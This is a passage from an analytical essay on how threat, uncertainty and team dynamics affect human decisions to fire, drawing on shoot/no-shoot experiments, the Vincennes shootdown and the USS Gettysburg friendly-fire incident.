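Independence matters just as much when several people report the same thing. The new odds that a contact is hostile equal the old odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence. If the odds start at 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) and a petty officer reports something that is three times likelier if the contact is hostile than if it is not, the odds become 3 to 4 (43%). Each further independent report of the same strength triples the odds again, but a report that only repeats what a colleague said should not change them.

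| Number of reports | Chance that the contact is hostile, if the reports are independent | Chance if all of them echo the first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 43% |
| 2 | 69% | 43% |
| 3 | 87% | 43% |
| 4 | 95% | 43% |

On the Vincennes, four people believed the airliner was descending, but Crowe doubted that they had reached that view independently. A captain in the CIC or a later investigator who treats such accounts as independent, when people are repeating one another, will be far too confident in them.

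A supervisor often won't know whether the reports are independent. Four people are much more likely to agree if they are echoing one another, so their agreement is a sign that they may be doing so. Suppose each person working alone would report a hostile contact 60% of the time if the contact is hostile and 20% of the time if it is harmless. If the supervisor initially thinks echoing and independence are equally likely, four matching reports justify only about a 48% probability that the contact is hostile. That is well below 69%, the midpoint between the 43% for echoed reports and the 95% for independent ones. Asking each person what they saw on their own console could therefore be more useful than a fifth report.

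A label on a display can be an echo too. The "F-14" on the Vincennes's large screen was only the crew's own guess.

### When settling early is correct

Settling early can be right if most contacts of a certain kind are hostile and delay is fatal. Suppose 95% of the contacts that behave in a certain way are attackers (odds of 19 to 1). Seeing a sign that harmless contacts show three times as often as attackers do would lower the chance of an attack only to 86%, and a second such sign would lower it to 68%. If the captain would fire at either probability, checking would take time without changing the decision. A ballistic missile heading for a ship in the Red Sea comes close to this case.

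Some laboratory evidence also supports relying on what usually happens. In one comparison in *Time-pressure effects on performance in a base-rate task* (2004), time pressure made people predict the likelier of two outcomes more often, and they did better as a result. The benefit depends on knowing which outcome is likelier.

The defense is weaker for the Vincennes. Airliners and military aircraft both used Bandar Abbas, and even an F-14 from there was not necessarily on an attack run. The cruiser USS Halsey had warned an F-14 away the day before. Crowe's argument that Rogers could suspect the contact "until proved otherwise" is better understood as a rule about how to act. A captain can prepare to fire at a contact, or even fire at it, while still unsure what it is. But a crew may mistake this precaution for a finding that the contact is hostile and stop checking.

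Officers also have to judge whether delay would be fatal. Cohen and colleagues found that less experienced officers typically stopped thinking and were ready to shoot once their ship was within the official range of the contact's weapons. More experienced officers considered the ranges at which that enemy had fired before, the visibility, and what the pilot would have to do before launching, such as change altitude. This often gave them more time. Cohen and colleagues advise officers to act immediately unless three conditions all hold: the risk of waiting is acceptable, a mistake would have serious consequences, and something about the situation is unusual.

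Researchers could distinguish a justified prior belief from freezing by giving crews the same reports in different orders. If the reports do not go out of date, multiplying the odds gives the same result in any order, so crews that reason well should reach the same conclusion. A crew that freezes would stay closer to whatever it heard first. Researchers could also vary the proportion of hostile contacts and tell the crews what it is. A justified belief should change with that proportion, whereas a frozen one would depend more on the first label. Noise or a deadline should make freezing worse even if every crew hears the same reports. Crews would probably also freeze on "harmless" and miss real attacks as a result.

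An investigator studying a single incident has to find out whether anyone made the quick checks that could have changed the decision. Rogers was still waiting for radar signals from the aircraft when it was 20 miles away, so he had not yet settled on the belief that it was hostile. His air-warfare officer did not verify the altitude, but overload or trust in the petty officers could explain that just as well as settling too early could.

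## Whether threat makes people readier to shoot

Two crews with the same evidence and the same doubts about a contact can still act differently because one needs less evidence to fire. Threat might increase mistaken attacks by making people readier to fire, by making them worse at telling hostile contacts from harmless ones, or both. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate these two effects. Most of the evidence comes from police officers and soldiers who had to decide whether to shoot at people on a screen.

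### Sensitivity and response bias

Firing at a hostile target is a hit, and failing to fire at one is a miss. Firing at a harmless target is a false alarm. The hit rate, H, is the share of hostile targets that a person fires at, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of harmless targets they fire at. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the person tells the two kinds of target apart, whatever their readiness to fire. Response bias, written c, is how ready they are to fire at a given strength of evidence. Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, calculate them as follows:

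d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −0.5 × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A person who guesses has a sensitivity of 0, and one who rarely errs has a sensitivity of about 3. A bias of 0 means the percentage of hostile targets a person fails to fire at equals the percentage of harmless ones they fire at. A negative bias means they lean toward firing.

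In the theory, every target gives an impression of hostility, and a person fires when that impression is stronger than some cutoff. The impression is stronger on average for hostile targets, but it varies so much that some non-hostile targets seem more hostile than some hostile ones. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages for the two kinds of target, and bias is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between those averages. Moving the cutoff reduces one kind of error but increases the other.

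Suppose a crew with a sensitivity of 1.5 meets 1,000 contacts, of which 50 are hostile, and its bias moves from 0 to −0.5.

| Response bias | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Attackers stopped, out of 50 | Harmless contacts fired on, out of 950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 23% | 39 | 215 |
| −0.5 | 89% | 40% | 45 | 381 |

The crew stops about 6 more attackers and fires on about 166 more harmless contacts, or roughly 27 for each extra attacker stopped. The change is worthwhile only if letting an attacker through is more than 27 times as bad as firing on a harmless contact. If half the contacts were hostile, the same change would stop about 61 more attackers and fire on about 87 more harmless contacts, which is less than two for each extra attacker stopped. Real crews fire on far fewer harmless contacts than this invented crew, but for them too, a small increase in readiness to fire mostly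 adds mistakes when attackers are rare.

If the crew's sensitivity fell from 1.5 to 1 while its bias stayed at 0, hits would drop from 77% to 69% and false alarms would rise from 23% to 31%. A shift in bias toward shooting also raises false alarms, but it raises hits too, so the hit rate is needed to tell the two changes apart.

### Police officers facing an opponent who shoots back

*Shoot or don't shoot?* (Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans, 2012) reports the best-known experiment on threat and readiness to shoot. Thirty-six police officers, with an average of 15 years' service, stood five meters from a life-size video in which suspects suddenly appeared and either drew a gun and fired or showed empty hands and surrendered. According to *The Anxiety Bias*, a summary of the experiment, in 48 trials a cannon could fire small plastic projectiles at the officers' legs when a suspect was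 armed, and it hit each officer five to seven times. In another 48 trials, the officers knew the cannon was off. With the cannon on, officers reported more anxiety and their hearts beat faster.

They also made more mistakes with the cannon on, shooting 18.3% of the surrendering suspects, compared with 11.8% with it off, according to Li and Cui (2026), *Cognitive decision-making in police use of force*. They fired slightly sooner at armed suspects, after 467 milliseconds instead of 493, but less accurately. In a later experiment by the same group, threat raised the rate of mistaken shootings from 9.7% to 16.5%, and three weeks of training did not remove the effect.

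Nieuwenhuys and colleagues concluded that threat had biased the officers toward shooting. The timing of the shots supports this conclusion. Mistaken shots came 80 to 100 milliseconds sooner than correct ones, which suggests that officers fired before they could see whether the suspect had a gun. The evidence-accumulation model predicts such fast errors when people start out close to deciding to shoot. Many officers also said that when the cannon was on, the first sight of a suspect was often enough to make them fire.

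The rise in false alarms alone is weaker evidence that threat makes people readier to shoot. If the officers had fired at 98% of armed suspects in both conditions (an invented figure), their calculated bias would have moved from about −0.4 to −0.6, but their calculated sensitivity would also have fallen from 3.2 to 3.0. When people already shoot at nearly every armed target, their hit rate has little room to rise, so a greater readiness to fire can look partly like poorer judgment.

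### Soldiers and recruits under threat of electric shock

*Neural Dynamics of Shooting Decisions and the Switch from Freeze to Fight* (Hashemi, Gladwin and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which 54 police recruits and 22 civilians lay in a brain scanner and saw one of two opponents draw either a gun or a phone. They had to press a button if they saw a gun and do nothing if they saw a phone. A wrong or badly timed response brought an electric shock with one opponent but not with the other. The hit rate, meaning the share of guns to which participants responded correctly, was low enough that it could rise.

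Recruits facing the dangerous opponent shot faster and were more often right when the opponent had a gun, but they also shot more often when the opponent had a phone. This pattern is consistent with a stronger bias toward shooting. Civilians were also more often right when the opponent had a gun, but showed no clear increase in mistaken shots. The rules may have encouraged firing, because participants could get a shock for shooting too late but not for holding fire too late.

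The recruits' hearts slowed more while they waited for the dangerous opponent to draw than while they waited for the safe one, then sped up when it was time to shoot. They also stood more still with the dangerous opponent in a separate session on a balance platform. Hashemi and colleagues interpret this as a brief freeze that prepares people to act. Consistent with that interpretation, recruits with more activity in a midbrain region linked to freezing made correct shots sooner.

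A smaller experiment found a similar effect among soldiers. Spangler, Gamble and colleagues (2018), in *Intra-Individual Variability in Vagal Control Is Associated With Response Inhibition Under Stress*, tested 25 US soldiers with a rifle in a simulator that surrounded them with screens. In each trial, two figures appeared for two seconds, and in half of the trials one held a pistol. Mistakes brought a shock in one condition and a harmless vibration in the other. When a shock was possible, the soldiers fired in 16% of the trials in which neither figure was armed, compared with 12% when it was not. This result does not show whether their bias or their sensitivity changed.

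The study by Cantelon and colleagues was larger and found no such effect. Its 79 soldiers each took part on two days. A figure in friendly or enemy camouflage walked toward them in virtual reality, and they had to shoot it or let it pass. They received a shock for mistakes on one day and a vibration on the other. The researchers blended the two camouflage patterns to make some decisions harder.

Sensitivity was 1.4 when soldiers were at risk of a shock and 1.1 when they were not, but neither this difference nor the difference in bias was statistically clear. Soldiers at risk of a shock did fire at enemies from farther away, and therefore sooner. They also rated their certainty lower, at 3.3 out of 5 instead of 3.8.

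Uncertainty had a clearer effect than the threat of shock. When the camouflage was blended, false alarms rose from about 12% to about 28%, and the soldiers' bias shifted toward shooting whether or not they risked a shock. The average rates suggest that they leaned toward holding fire when the pattern was clear (a bias of about 0.1 with the threat of shock and 0.4 without it) and very slightly toward firing when it was blended (about −0.1 and −0.2). Uncertainty can therefore make people readier to fire even without added danger.

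This study is only weak evidence that threat has no effect on bias. The shock did not increase the soldiers' reported anxiety or their cortisol, although their hearts beat somewhat faster in the shooting task. Each soldier made only 15 shooting decisions a day, so the estimates of individual error rates are crude.

The formulas could also have missed a change in readiness because they do not account for response time. In *How race affects evidence accumulation during the decision to shoot*, Pleskac, Cesario and Johnson (2017) describe this problem in research on racial bias, which tends to show up in participants' errors when they have 630 milliseconds to respond but in their response times when they have 850. Soldiers who fired sooner and with less confidence may likewise have needed less evidence but still had enough time to avoid extra mistakes.

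### Heart rate, cortisol and mistaken shots

Mistaken shots are common even without an added threat. In *Heart rate of fire*, Biggs, Jensen and Kelly (2024) had 18 volunteers complete 32 video scenarios in a US Marine Corps shooting simulator while wearing heart monitors. The volunteers fired on someone harmless in 26 of 125 scenarios with no enemy (20.8%) and in 44 of 217 with an obvious enemy (20.3%). The paper prints 173 rather than 217, but its percentage and its overall total of 410 imply 217. When the enemy at first seemed harmless, the rate was only 4 in 68 (5.9%), although those scenarios used just four different videos.

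More than three quarters of the scenarios required the volunteers to shoot at some point, because the researchers wanted firing to become the habitual response. This design alone could produce many mistaken shots. Each additional harmless person in a scenario nearly tripled the odds of one.

Higher heart rates were also associated with more mistakes. The odds of hitting someone harmless were 7% higher for each additional percentage point of a volunteer's maximum heart rate. This does not show that stress caused the errors, because Biggs and colleagues pooled the scenarios from all 18 volunteers, and a few with fast heart rates and poor judgment could account for the association.

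Akinola and Mendes (2012), in *Stress-induced cortisol facilitates threat-related decision making among police officers*, had officers deal with an angry citizen, played by an actor, while two evaluators watched. The officers then did a computer task in which they pressed one key to shoot men holding guns and another to spare men holding objects such as phones. Among the 73 officers in the analysis, those whose cortisol, a stress hormone, rose most shot more of the armed men than the others did, and about as many of the unarmed men.

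The correlation was modest (−0.25), and there was no unstressed comparison group. The officers started the task right after a five-minute role play, when cortisol would barely have begun to rise. The officers with high cortisol may therefore just have been those who took the whole exercise more seriously.

The scoring also favored shooting. Officers lost 40 points for sparing an armed man but only 20 for shooting an unarmed one, and they gained 10 points for shooting an armed man and 5 for sparing an unarmed one. Shooting therefore had the higher expected score whenever the chance of a gun was above one in three. Yet the officers failed to shoot armed men slightly more often (11%) than they shot unarmed ones (8%).

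### Where officers look when they decide correctly

Li and Cui reviewed 15 eye-tracking studies of police decisions to use force and found that correct decisions are usually associated with looking at what the suspect is holding. In a study by Vickers and Lewinski, 11 elite officers and 13 novices faced a person who pulled out either a gun or a phone. The elite officers looked at the object more often over their last six fixations (steady looks at one spot). The share rose from 18% to 71%, and reached 86% in trials where they succeeded. Novices looked at the object 34% of the time, and in 84% of trials they glanced at their own weapon late in the encounter. Novices shot the person with the phone 61.5% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the elite officers.

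In another study in the review, tactical officers spent much longer than patrol officers watching suspects' hands and hips, and much less time watching their faces. Experts also kept watching the right place when a suspect briefly disappeared from view, while novices' gaze wandered. These groups differed in training, age and how they were selected, so the comparisons don't prove that differences in gaze caused the better decisions.

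People under threat may fire too early even when they are looking at the suspect. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues tracked the eyes of 20 of their officers and found that threat made them shoot more surrendering suspects but barely changed where they looked or for how long. However, the suspects jumped out from behind objects, which left little time to look anywhere else. Threat can also reduce what people see. In *Effects of anxiety on handgun shooting behavior of police officers* (2010), a pilot study with seven officers, the officers blinked more when an opponent occasionally fired soap cartridges at them, and had their eyes closed 2.6% of the time instead of 0.7%.

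### Why the results conflict

The experiments threatened people in different ways. A cannon that fires when a suspect does makes the suspect dangerous, while a shock for mistakes makes both kinds of error painful. Cantelon and colleagues cite other experiments in which unpredictable shocks, unrelated to what participants did, made them better at withholding a response. This fits the pooled finding by Shields and colleagues that stress helps people stop a habitual action. Threat therefore does not make people readier to shoot in general. It seems more likely to do so when it comes from the target or depends on the decision, although results from soldiers in blended-camouflage trials show that it does not always do so.

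The threats also differed in strength. The plastic projectiles made officers anxious, but the shock in the largest military study did not make participants anxious, so it is unsurprising that it had no effect on errors. Even the strongest of these threats is far weaker than a real gunfight, and nobody knows whether the effect of threat keeps growing as danger increases.

Experience may protect people from the effects of threat, but years of service are apparently not enough. The officers in the cannon experiment had served for 15 years on average and still shot more surrendering suspects under threat. In another study that Li and Cui describe, regular officers became more anxious when an opponent could fire back, but members of special arrest teams did not, and their shots stayed equally accurate. Arrest teams choose their members carefully, however, so selection may explain the difference.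 The study also measured marksmanship rather than the choice of whom to shoot.

The danger of failing to shoot an armed suspect also matters. The police-cadet study *Shoot or Don't Shoot? Tactical Gaze Control and Visual Attention Training* cites an experiment in which suspects took 360 milliseconds to raise a gun and fire, while officers who already had their guns aimed took 380 milliseconds to respond. An officer who waits to be certain may therefore be shot first. In one simulator study, many participants told the researchers that they had deliberately shot at everyone because this seemed to give them a better chance of not being "shot."

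Laboratory tasks may exaggerate people's readiness to shoot, though, because killing an innocent person in a simulator has no lasting consequences. According to other research cited in the cadet study, Norwegian officers in real confrontations tended to hold their fire until an attack began.

People can also mistake aggressive behaviour for evidence that someone is armed. *Perception during use of force and the likelihood of firing* reports an exercise in which 24 trainees met three role players. All 24 fired on the armed one, 6 on an unarmed one who acted aggressively, and 2 on an unarmed one who was passive. A task with many aggressive but unarmed people would produce more false alarms than one with passive unarmed people, even if the threat to the participants were the same.

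### From a trigger to a console

A supervisor in a combat information center sees symbols and numbers, usually has more than half a second to decide, and authorizes someone else to fire. There are still reasons to expect some of the findings to apply.

A captain under attack is in danger from the same contact that he or she has to judge, and firing may end the danger, as it seemed to for the officers facing the cannon. The evidence on a display is also often more ambiguous than a gun in someone's hand. Ambiguity shifted soldiers toward shooting even without the risk of a shock, so it could also affect supervisors far from any danger. If a frightened operator needs less evidence than usual to call a contact hostile, even a calm supervisor will receive a label that is biased toward an attack.

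But officers in the cannon experiment typically erred by shooting before they could take in what the suspect was holding. A supervisor with a minute to decide has time to check an aircraft's altitude, ask a question and reconsider. Experienced officers in the Navy's simulated combat information center erred mostly by failing to act, though they were in no danger.

In the most relevant experiment, *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (2012), a suspect approached police officers with either a plastic knife or one that gave electric shocks. The officers either fired or said when they would fire. The electric knife made them fire earlier, but it did not change when they said they would fire or how far away they judged the suspect to be. If approving an attack is like saying when to fire, threat may affect approvals less than it affects trigger pulls. But a captain's spoken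 order launches a real missile, so it may be more like the officers' real shots than their spoken answers.

Judging how threatening a contact is and deciding to fire at it are also separate steps. *When the response does not match the threat* found that people's ratings of how threatening someone was predicted very well whether they would shoot, except in ambiguous cases, where the ratings predicted it poorly. People seemed to apply extra rules of their own when they were unsure. Supervisors have formal rules of engagement for such cases, which could make them more or less likely to approve an attack, depending on the rules. Researchers therefore can't infer how readily supervisors would approve an attack just by asking them how hostile each contact looks.

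On balance, it seems plausible that a captain whose own ship is under attack becomes modestly readier to shoot. Fear for their own safety can hardly explain a mistaken approval by a supervisor at a distant headquarters, but unclear evidence and a strong expectation of attack still could.

None of these experiments had supervisors authorize other people to fire at symbols on a display. A direct test would show the same officers comparable contacts with and without a believable threat to themselves, and have them fire in some trials and only give the order in others. It would need enough hostile and harmless contacts to calculate both sensitivity and bias, and it should vary how rare attackers are.

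In such a test, using scenarios like the Navy's, an officer would need more than three hours to judge 100 harmless contacts under a single condition, even if there were no hostile ones. With that many harmless contacts per condition, a rise in one officer's false alarms from 12% to 18% could still easily be due to chance, so researchers would have to test many officers.

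## Why a crew may fail to correct its captain

If a captain becomes too ready to fire, or decides too early that a contact is hostile, other people in the room are watching the same contact, and crews on nearby ships may be too. In team checking, people compare a colleague's reports and decisions with what they know themselves and point out any conflict. The US Navy uses the term "forceful backup" for crew members speaking up or stepping in when a colleague or superior is about to make a mistake. Commanders also have a duty to overrule a subordinate who is about to make a dangerous mistake.

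### What it takes to correct a mistake

To correct a captain, a crew member needs information from a different source than the mistake, enough time for the correction to matter, and the willingness to contradict a superior. On the Vincennes, the officer who called out "possible COMAIR" had such information, but he raised it only as a possibility and did not give his evidence or ask Rogers to hold fire. The captain of USS Sides also had independent information but did not pass on his doubts.

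Urging crews to speak up helps much less when they all depend on one source. Suppose five people each have a 40% chance of noticing a mistake. If they use separate sources, their chances are independent, but if they all read the same display, they either all notice the mistake or all miss it. The table shows the chance that at least one of them notices the mistake and tells the captain.

| | Each person who notices has a 50% chance of speaking up | Everyone who notices speaks up |
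|---|---|---|
| Five separate sources | 67% | 92% |
| One shared source | 39% | 40% |

These figures are invented, but they show why courage can't substitute for independent information. Making everyone willing to speak raises the chance of a correction by 25 percentage points when crew members have separate sources, but by only about one point when they share a single source.

### Stress and the loss of team perspective

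Stress may also make people think less about their colleagues. James Driskell, Eduardo Salas and Joan Johnston tested this in *Does Stress Lead to a Loss of Team Perspective?* (1999). They reasoned that if stress narrows attention to fewer cues, people may also stop paying attention to the rest of their team. Teams carried out a decision task with or without stress, and the researchers measured how far members saw the task from the team's point of view or only from their own. Stress shifted people toward their own point of view, and this narrower view was associated with poorer team performance.

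The link between perspective and performance is a correlation, so stress may have harmed both separately. The experiment also did not test whether juniors would contradict a commander who was about to fire. Still, it suggests how checking might fail in a combat information center. A sailor under stress might keep reading out ranges correctly but stop considering what the captain doesn't know.

In an experiment published in 1991, Driskell and Salas found that stress made both leaders and subordinates more receptive to what their partners told them. If the same is true on a warship, a captain under attack may be more open to correction than people expect. But the crew would also be more inclined to accept the captain's view, and so less likely to challenge it.

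### How USS Gettysburg fired on its own side's jets

In the early hours of December 22, 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defense for the USS Harry S. Truman carrier strike group in the Red Sea. Its crew mistook two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired a missile at each. The two aviators in the first jet ejected just before it was hit. The second missile missed by about 100 feet, and nobody was seriously hurt. A year later the Navy released its command investigation with many of the conclusions blacked out. The official summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists a lack of forceful backup on the cruiser among the causes, along with too little joint training and poor cohesion in the strike group.

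The Truman's aircraft attacked Houthi targets in Yemen for the first time that night, and the Houthis responded sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. The strike group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, and more drones were reportedly in the air, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships. Air Force Times reports that this surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern.

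The jets then received orders to return to the carrier. Some messages went unacknowledged, and observers on the Gettysburg came to believe that all friendly aircraft had already landed. Meanwhile, the watch in the CIC was changing over (The Aviationist, *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment*, 2025). Because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser, the crew had to reduce the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots. A radar plane overhead was also having radar trouble. The two Super Hornets appeared on the cruiser's screens as "unknown."

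The Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26 p.m. Greenwich time. At 11:25, the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly symbols on a contact that others had labeled an enemy missile. Someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." For almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain, who appears to have been on the strike group's staff rather than the cruiser's, gave no order to cancel an engagement, hold fire or cease fire. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

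### Equipment that could not vouch for a friend

Two systems should have shown that the jets were friendly. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) equipment sends a coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Link 16 is a data network that ships and aircraft use to share positions and identities. Both had been failing for weeks, and Link 16 had gone down for about three hours that evening, until just after 9 p.m. IFF sometimes displayed out-of-date returns or failed to match them with the ship's other tracking data. The watchstanders on duty did not know that IFF wasn't working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

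Not knowing that IFF was unreliable could matter a great deal. Suppose, with invented figures, that working IFF gets a reply from 49 out of 50 friendly aircraft and never from a missile. A missing reply is 50 times likelier from a missile than from a friendly aircraft. If a crew otherwise thinks the two equally likely, a missing reply raises the chance of a missile to 98%. If IFF fails half the time, a missing reply is only about twice as likely from a missile, and the chance is about 66%. Anyone who knew of the fault could have mentioned it in a single remark hours before the jets appeared, and the captain would then have known that a missing reply was weak evidence.

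The Aviationist also states that no mechanical failures contributed to the shootdown, which is hard to reconcile with its own description of the faults. The investigators cited the deficient equipment in their verdict on the captain. But the faults do not fully explain the shootdown. A Navy official told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, yet friendly-fire shootdowns were rare even though more than 30 warships had taken part in this kind of fighting.

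### Who had the information

Investigators found that watchstanders across the strike group "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident," according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The Navy had trained and certified them in forceful backup, but they failed to apply it.

The Truman was conducting flight operations, so people aboard presumably knew that jets were still in the air, but people on the Gettysburg thought the jets had all landed. The strike group as a whole could have had enough information to prevent the shots even if no single person on the cruiser had it.

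Members of the Gettysburg's CIC team did not understand the timing or the plan for the aircraft's return, so they could not use that information as an independent check on IFF. Someone who knew when and by what route the jets were due back would have had reason to suspect that an unknown contact was one of them, whatever IFF showed. The cruiser had taken no part in planning the strikes, and the air wing had failed to circulate its air-defense briefing to every unit involved.

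The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group and had rejoined it in the Red Sea about three days before the shootdown. Before the deployment, a shortage of supply tankers had cut a joint exercise from ten days to two. One strike group official told investigators that they had no chance to find out what did not work and try something else. The more direct harm was that the cruiser's crew did not know what the carrier's aircraft were going to do, but people who rarely work together may also be slower to challenge one another.

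Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators faulted people up and down the chain of command for not spotting warning signs or not voicing concerns, and for relying too much on the ship's technology. Missing a warning sign and keeping quiet about one are different failures. Encouragement, or a captain who welcomes objections, may help a sailor who has doubts to voice them, but a sailor who believes that a missile is coming has no objection to raise.

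According to the investigation, the Gettysburg's CIC team believed that the jets were missiles, so the main problem on the cruiser was probably a shared false belief rather than fear of contradicting the captain. The strike group's staff, however, received a direct sign of the mistake and still gave no order. Communication may also have broken down, since TWZ reports that people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. If they did not hear the calls, more forceful wording might not have helped.

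### Was there really enough time?

Time pressure could have caused the shootdown even if the watchstanders had enough time, because a false belief that time is short also creates pressure. The investigators' finding concerns only the time actually available. An anti-ship cruise missile flying at 600 miles an hour covers 10 miles a minute, so a crew that thinks it sees one 20 miles away believes it has two minutes before impact. Someone who knows that the contact is a jet coming in to land has no such deadline.

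The Gettysburg's crew therefore probably felt time pressure because they had already misidentified the jets. The pressure could then have discouraged them from checking, leaving the mistake uncorrected. But it cannot explain why they first thought all friendly aircraft had landed, why nobody told the watch about IFF, or why the crew did not know the plan. People had hours or weeks to correct those problems.

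The five minutes without an order began with the first report of an engagement, when a missile had been fired or was about to be, so they came too late to save the first jet. According to Air Force Times, by the time commanders saw the disaster coming, it was too late to prevent it by calling "Bittersweet," the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire. The investigators thought the admiral commanding the strike group should have stopped the second shot. But the cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute, so he would have had to learn of the first engagement, doubt it and get an order through in that time.

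This does not excuse the rest of the delay, because a third jet was on the cruiser's list of targets and an order to cease fire was still urgent after the second launch. The person who should have given it did not need to identify every contact first, since a temporary halt would have protected the jets while others checked. But a halt is risky when real missiles may be arriving, and there was apparently some confusion over whether the Houthi attack had ended.

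### Physiological and psychological factors

The investigators also wrote that "physiological and psychological factors" may have reduced the CIC watchstanders' ability to understand what was happening. Business Insider reports that the investigators mentioned fatigue as a possible contributor. This is consistent with the finding that the watchstanders had sufficient information, because a person can have information on a screen without taking it in or understanding it.

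Stress is a plausible factor. Greitzer and Andrews (2008), writing on how people identify friend and foe in combat, describe it as a source of biases and expectations that lead to mistakes. The Gettysburg's crew had recently faced real missiles, which could have made them expect another. But the investigators wrote only "may have," and the published accounts include no measurements of the sailors' stress. Fatigue is also distinct from acute stress. Even a calm crew could have made this mistake after being told that all friendly aircraft were down, while trusting an IFF system that did not work.

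The evidence for organizational causes is much stronger than the evidence for stress, because investigators could establish when equipment failed, how long the ships had trained together and who had received the plan. They could not establish as firmly what a sailor felt at 11:25. An inquiry may therefore understate the role of stress, but that does not justify assuming stress was the main cause. Most plausibly, poor preparation left the crew with a mistaken understanding of the situation, and strain made it harder to correct in the last few minutes.

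### Opposite verdicts on two captains

The investigation concluded that Hodges's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent" and that action at several levels could have prevented it. His mistake killed nobody, but investigators judged him more harshly than Crowe and Crist had judged Rogers, whose decision to fire on the airliner they upheld.

The two judgments differ partly because they rest on different standards. Crowe and Crist asked whether Rogers had acted properly on the information he had, some of which was false. The Gettysburg investigators compared the decision with the "totality of information available" to the captain. They acknowledged that he had poor awareness of the situation, that his team could not help him regain it, and that earlier decisions, some beyond his control, had constrained him. But they held that he could have understood and reduced the problems with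 his equipment and his crew's proficiency.

Rogers would have fared worse by that standard, because the airliner's true altitude was available on a console near him. Crowe's standard would have given Hodges a better defense, since real missiles had threatened his ships that night and his team mistook the jets for more missiles.

The facts also differed. Rogers faced an aircraft from a country whose boats were firing on American forces, and no check available to him could have proved that it was civilian. The Gettysburg's contacts were jets from its own strike group, which had planned their flights and could talk to them by radio. Its captain was responsible for defending those jets and had more opportunity to identify them, so a stricter verdict is defensible even if both captains were held to the same standard. Neither inquiry measured stress, so the verdicts are not evidence of which captain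 was under more of it.

The Gettysburg investigation also assigned blame more widely. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in the Middle East at the time of the shootdown, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the strike group. He thought an accurate assessment would have encouraged a questioning attitude and more effective backup. Another captain replaced Hodges in January 2025. The Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'* reports a Navy official's statement that the people involved had faced consequences ranging from losing a watch qualification to military-justice procedures. The Navy has not published who received which.

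### Friendly-fire losses in 2026

Kuwaiti air defenses shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait on March 2, 2026, local time, during the US war with Iran. All six aviators ejected and survived. In its initial statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM, the US command for the region, described active combat that included attacks by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones, and said the cause was under investigation.

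On December 4, 2026, a US Air Force F-16 crashed near the Strait of Hormuz, and rescuers recovered its pilot in good condition. In a preliminary assessment two days later, the US military attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). An unnamed US official confirmed to Toropin (2026, *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*) that American forces had fired on the jet. It was still unclear whether they had hit it directly (Slayton, 2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*). Iran's armed forces said the other aircraft was also an F-16, but the American statement did not identify it.

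The Pentagon has announced that it will replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting." The new term does not identify a cause. Faulty equipment, a misunderstood message or a hasty judgment can all lead people to target the wrong aircraft. The military said the loss followed Iranian drone and missile threats and happened in a "highly dynamic operating environment." Those conditions were stressors, but neither the initial statement on the F-15Es nor the preliminary assessment of the F-16 loss includes a finding that stress affected whoever fired or that a colleague could have stopped them.

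## When rapid expert recognition can be trusted

When nobody corrects a captain in time, approval of weapon use depends on how well the captain interprets the contact. Experienced officers often recognize a situation almost at once and know what to do without comparing alternatives. This can save time when there is little time to decide, but a mistaken recognition may feel as certain as a correct one.

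Naturalistic decision-making is the study of how experienced people make decisions on the job, usually with little time, uncertain information and a lot at stake. According to *Naturalistic Decision Making* (Klein, 2008), the US Army began funding several researchers in the field in the mid-1980s, and the Navy took an interest after the Vincennes shootdown. The psychologist Gary Klein helped found the field and developed its best-known theory.

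### From a familiar pattern to an action

Klein's recognition-primed decision model explains how people can act well without comparing options. *Implications of the Naturalistic Decision Making Framework for Information Dominance* (Klein, 1997) describes three versions of the model. In the simplest, a person recognizes a familiar pattern from cues. Recognizing it gives them a sense of which cues matter, an expectation of what will happen next, realistic goals and a typical action. An officer who sees a very fast contact coming from a hostile coast may recognize a missile, expect it to keep closing, and order the drilled response without considering any other.

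If the situation is unclear or something unexpected happens, the person first has to work out what is going on. They may compare the situation with ones they know, feature by feature, or build a story that would explain the evidence. If they are unsure about an action, they imagine carrying it out. They adopt it if it seems to work, try to fix any flaw they find, and turn to the next most typical action if they can't. They stop at the first workable action, which may not be the best one.

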